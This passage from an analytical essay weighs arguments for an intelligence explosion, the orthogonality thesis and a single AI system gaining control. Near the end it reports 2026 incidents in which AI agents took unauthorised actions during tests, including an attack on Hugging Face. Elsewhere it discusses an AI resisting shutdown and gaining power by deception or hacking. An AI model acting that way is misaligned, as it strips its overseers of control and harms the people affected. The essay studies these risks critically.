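Chalmers therefore adds a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent would then be at least 10 per cent better at designing its successor, so the gains would not shrink from one generation to the next. As evidence, he argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

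The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence is different from design ability.

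Greater speed doesn't make up for shrinking gains in intelligence. Chalmers considers machines that need two years of their own working time to design a successor twice as fast. The first generation would take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so there would be infinitely many generations within four years if physics allowed it. But if the gains in intelligence halved each time, the last machines would be enormously fast but only 1.21 times as intelligent as the first.

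The argument also needs a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" means something. IQ has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 110 is not 10 per cent more intelligent than someone with 100. Chalmers explicitly assumes that some measure can assign a value to every system, and accepts that one could question this. A more modest version would leave out intelligence and depend only on whether machines that are better at designing AI will design machines that are better still at designing AI.

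### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone cannot increase it indefinitely. He argued that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago could not have achieved what one can today, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He also thought self-improvement already happens in science, which produces tools that help scientists, but he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear because obstacles always slow it down.

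In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have much the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Someone who studied only chimpanzees might make a similar mistake and conclude that no primate could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky's other main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players in three days, without using any of the games people had recorded over centuries.

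The chimpanzee comparison is a good answer to the claim that the cleverest people mark the limit of intelligence. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because it could play millions of games inside a computer and get each result immediately, whereas a drug designer has to wait for a trial. Yudkowsky allows for some delay of this kind. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be fifty times as fast.

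He also answers Chollet's claim about obstacles by pointing to the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around shortages. But the economy has grown partly by using more workers, machines and energy, so its growth doesn't show that a fixed amount of research would keep producing equal improvements.

### Why returns might shrink

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might approach the human level. He disputes the rate of growth that arguments about AI risk assume. Researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold in that time. The industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. Replacing human researchers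 with machines would not make the remaining discoveries easier.

This evidence is particularly damaging to a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers a case in which improvement becomes easier as intelligence rises, so that intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. To justify this case, he asks readers to imagine a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, roughly in line with the history of computing. Thorstad replies that the effort behind those historical gains was not constant. He also cites a 1960 model of population growth that projected an infinite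 number of people by 2026.

Another of his objections depends more on the choice of units. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvement in tasks such as chess and Go, so Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. However, he measures performance at these games in Elo points. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning, and whether returns are shrinking depends on which unit is used.

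### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, largely avoid the problem of units by measuring how strongly AI progress feeds on itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI speeds up research, and research produces better algorithms. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power is needed to train a model to a given level. Progress accelerates without any extra people or computing power if

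(effect of research on efficiency) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set the first effect at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last effect at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

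Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its models made them about four times as productive. The index score of the company's best widely available model had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which gives the feedback a little over half the strength it needs.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. But 9 per cent is an average, and the effect of each extra point seems to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The result doesn't depend on whether index points are equal units of intelligence. If each point were split into two, each new point would bring half the gain in research productivity, but a given improvement in efficiency would add twice as many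 points, so the product would be the same.

Their model also shows that an acceleration wouldn't need general intelligence, because the only abilities in the loop are those that help improve algorithms. AI could therefore improve rapidly at programming and mathematics but slowly at tasks whose results are harder to check, such as managing a company. General intelligence would follow only if the better algorithms also improved these other abilities, which Chalmers assumes by using a single measure.

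An acceleration could also be brief. Thorstad describes an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the processes can be made faster but the rest can't. The whole algorithm can then run at most ten times as fast, however fast those nine-tenths become. Cunningham and colleagues call a similar case a growth spurt. A tenfold improvement would fall far short of Good's explosion, but it could still leave governments and competitors little time to react.

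### Indifferent goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. A very capable machine would therefore not necessarily have good intentions. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. A machine whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would not hate people, but it could calculate more digits if it had more computers and nobody switched it off.

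AIXI is a theoretical example of orthogonality, since it plans the same way whatever earns it reward. It would pursue a cruel goal as competently as a kind one. The idea of a supremely effective agent with bad ends is therefore not contradictory, although a machine people actually build might be different.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). In their view, the first premise requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and reflect on its goals, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals. The conclusion follows only if both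 premises use the same sense, and in that case they think at least one premise is false.

One can test this charge by replacing "intelligence" with "effectiveness at reaching goals" in both premises, which removes the double meaning. The premises are then that a machine could become far more effective than people at reaching its goals in most areas that matter, and that this effectiveness is compatible with almost any goal. Müller and Cannon could object that an agent with merely instrumental intelligence would be too limited to escape human control. Bribing the opponent, for instance, is not among the options a chess program evaluates. But a more effective agent would consider a wider range of means, and it could do so without questioning its final goal. A burglar can realise that he could steal the key instead of breaking the window without reconsidering whether he should break in.

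An agent could reflect on its final goal without giving it up. It would need some standard for judging the goal, and that standard might come from what it already wants. A person can understand why others love opera and still not care for it. People do change their goals after reflection, but they usually start with several conflicting values, so one value can give them a reason to revise another. If reason alone could lead any sufficiently intelligent agent to care about morality, the orthogonality thesis would be false. The view that it could is a serious position in moral philosophy, but it needs its own defence, which the charge of equivocation doesn't provide.

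The thesis also doesn't show that intelligent machines are likely to have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for moving from the claim that such machines are theoretically possible to the claim that they are likely. Developers deliberately train AI systems to have some aims rather than others, so an argument that hostile or indifferent goals are likely needs evidence about what training produces, as well as a definition that keeps intelligence and goals apart.

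### Intelligence and power

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligent machine to be able to act on its goals whether or not people agree. Bostrom argues that if superintelligence emerged within months or less, a single project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The faster capability grows, the more a project gains from a small head start. If capability doubled every week, a project four weeks ahead of its rivals would be sixteen times as capable. If it doubled every two years, the same project would be only about 3 per cent more capable. Shrinking returns would slow this growth and so weaken this argument too.

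Yudkowsky's case rests largely on the difference between humans and other animals. Humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and he thinks it hardly matters whether one calls the difference an intelligence gap. He also points out that an intelligent agent may find solutions that others wouldn't recognise even if they saw them. An engineer in 1517 who saw the plans for an air conditioner could not have known it would cool a house, because nobody had yet discovered how pressure affects the temperature of a gas.

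Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue that ancient humans had brains much like ours, so the power people have gained since then must come from accumulated knowledge and technology. *The intelligence explosion revisited (2018)* similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as tools. By this reasoning, a brilliant machine without equipment, money or people willing to help it might achieve little.

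Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans and have built no laboratories, which suggests that a certain level of intelligence is necessary for developing advanced technology. Humans existed for a long time before they built laboratories, which shows that this level is not sufficient. A new AI system would not have to repeat that history, because it could start with humanity's written knowledge and any tools that people connected it to. How much power it gained would depend partly on that access, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and partly on whether it could obtain more access by deception or hacking.

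Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether broad capability requires a single agent. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he expects it to come from many AI services that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit, another test it and a third look for mistakes. Together, the services could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services, without any of them having long-term plans for the world. Progress in AI could then accelerate without a machine that improves itself.

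Drexler's account shows that broad capability doesn't require a single set of goals. But he accepts that people could also build unified agents, and companies now sell models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers can also easily connect bounded services into a system that pursues a larger aim. His proposal is therefore more useful as a description of a safer way to build AI than as a prediction that nobody will build the dangerous kind.

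### Harm without general intelligence

Müller and Cannon reject the argument from superintelligence but still think AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. A program that can find flaws in power station software is dangerous in the hands of a criminal, even if it can't hold a conversation. To argue that the program is a risk, one needs to show only that it can find these flaws, that someone might use it to cause harm, and that the defences might fail. AI companies use the same reasoning when they set thresholds for particular dangers.

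An agent might also cause harm without a criminal directing it. In several incidents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents took unauthorised actions during tests. Their abilities were uneven and well short of superintelligence, so people can lose control of some of what a system does long before it surpasses them at everything. But the agents ran on broad language models, so these incidents are not evidence that a narrow program would behave the same way.

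It is harder to show that such abilities could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Joe Carlsmith tried to do this in 2021 without relying on an intelligence explosion. According to Thorstad, Carlsmith's argument appeals to more ordinary sources of power, such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad replies that slower progress would give people more time to respond and make it harder for a single system to take control. He adds that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe, so access to weapons is not enough to show that AI could cause one. His reply sets a high standard for claims about extinction, but a cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for a month would still be a disaster.

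Some of the arguments therefore depend much more than others on what intelligence is. The last column of the table gives the result if intelligence consists of many separate abilities that can improve at different rates.

| Argument | Single scale? | Breadth? | Effective pursuit of goals? | Steady returns? | If intelligence is many abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence will explode | Yes, in Chalmers's main version | Yes | No, if people direct the research | Yes | Survives only if better AI design improves the other abilities too |
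| The ability to improve AI will explode | No | No | No, if people direct the research | Yes | Survives, but other abilities may lag behind |
| A highly capable agent could have almost any goal | No | No | Yes | No | Survives |
| One system could take control | No | Yes, across the abilities that bring control | Yes | No, but rapid growth makes it more likely | Survives if one system has enough of those abilities |
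| A few dangerous abilities could cause severe harm | No | No | Only if no person directs the system | No | Survives |
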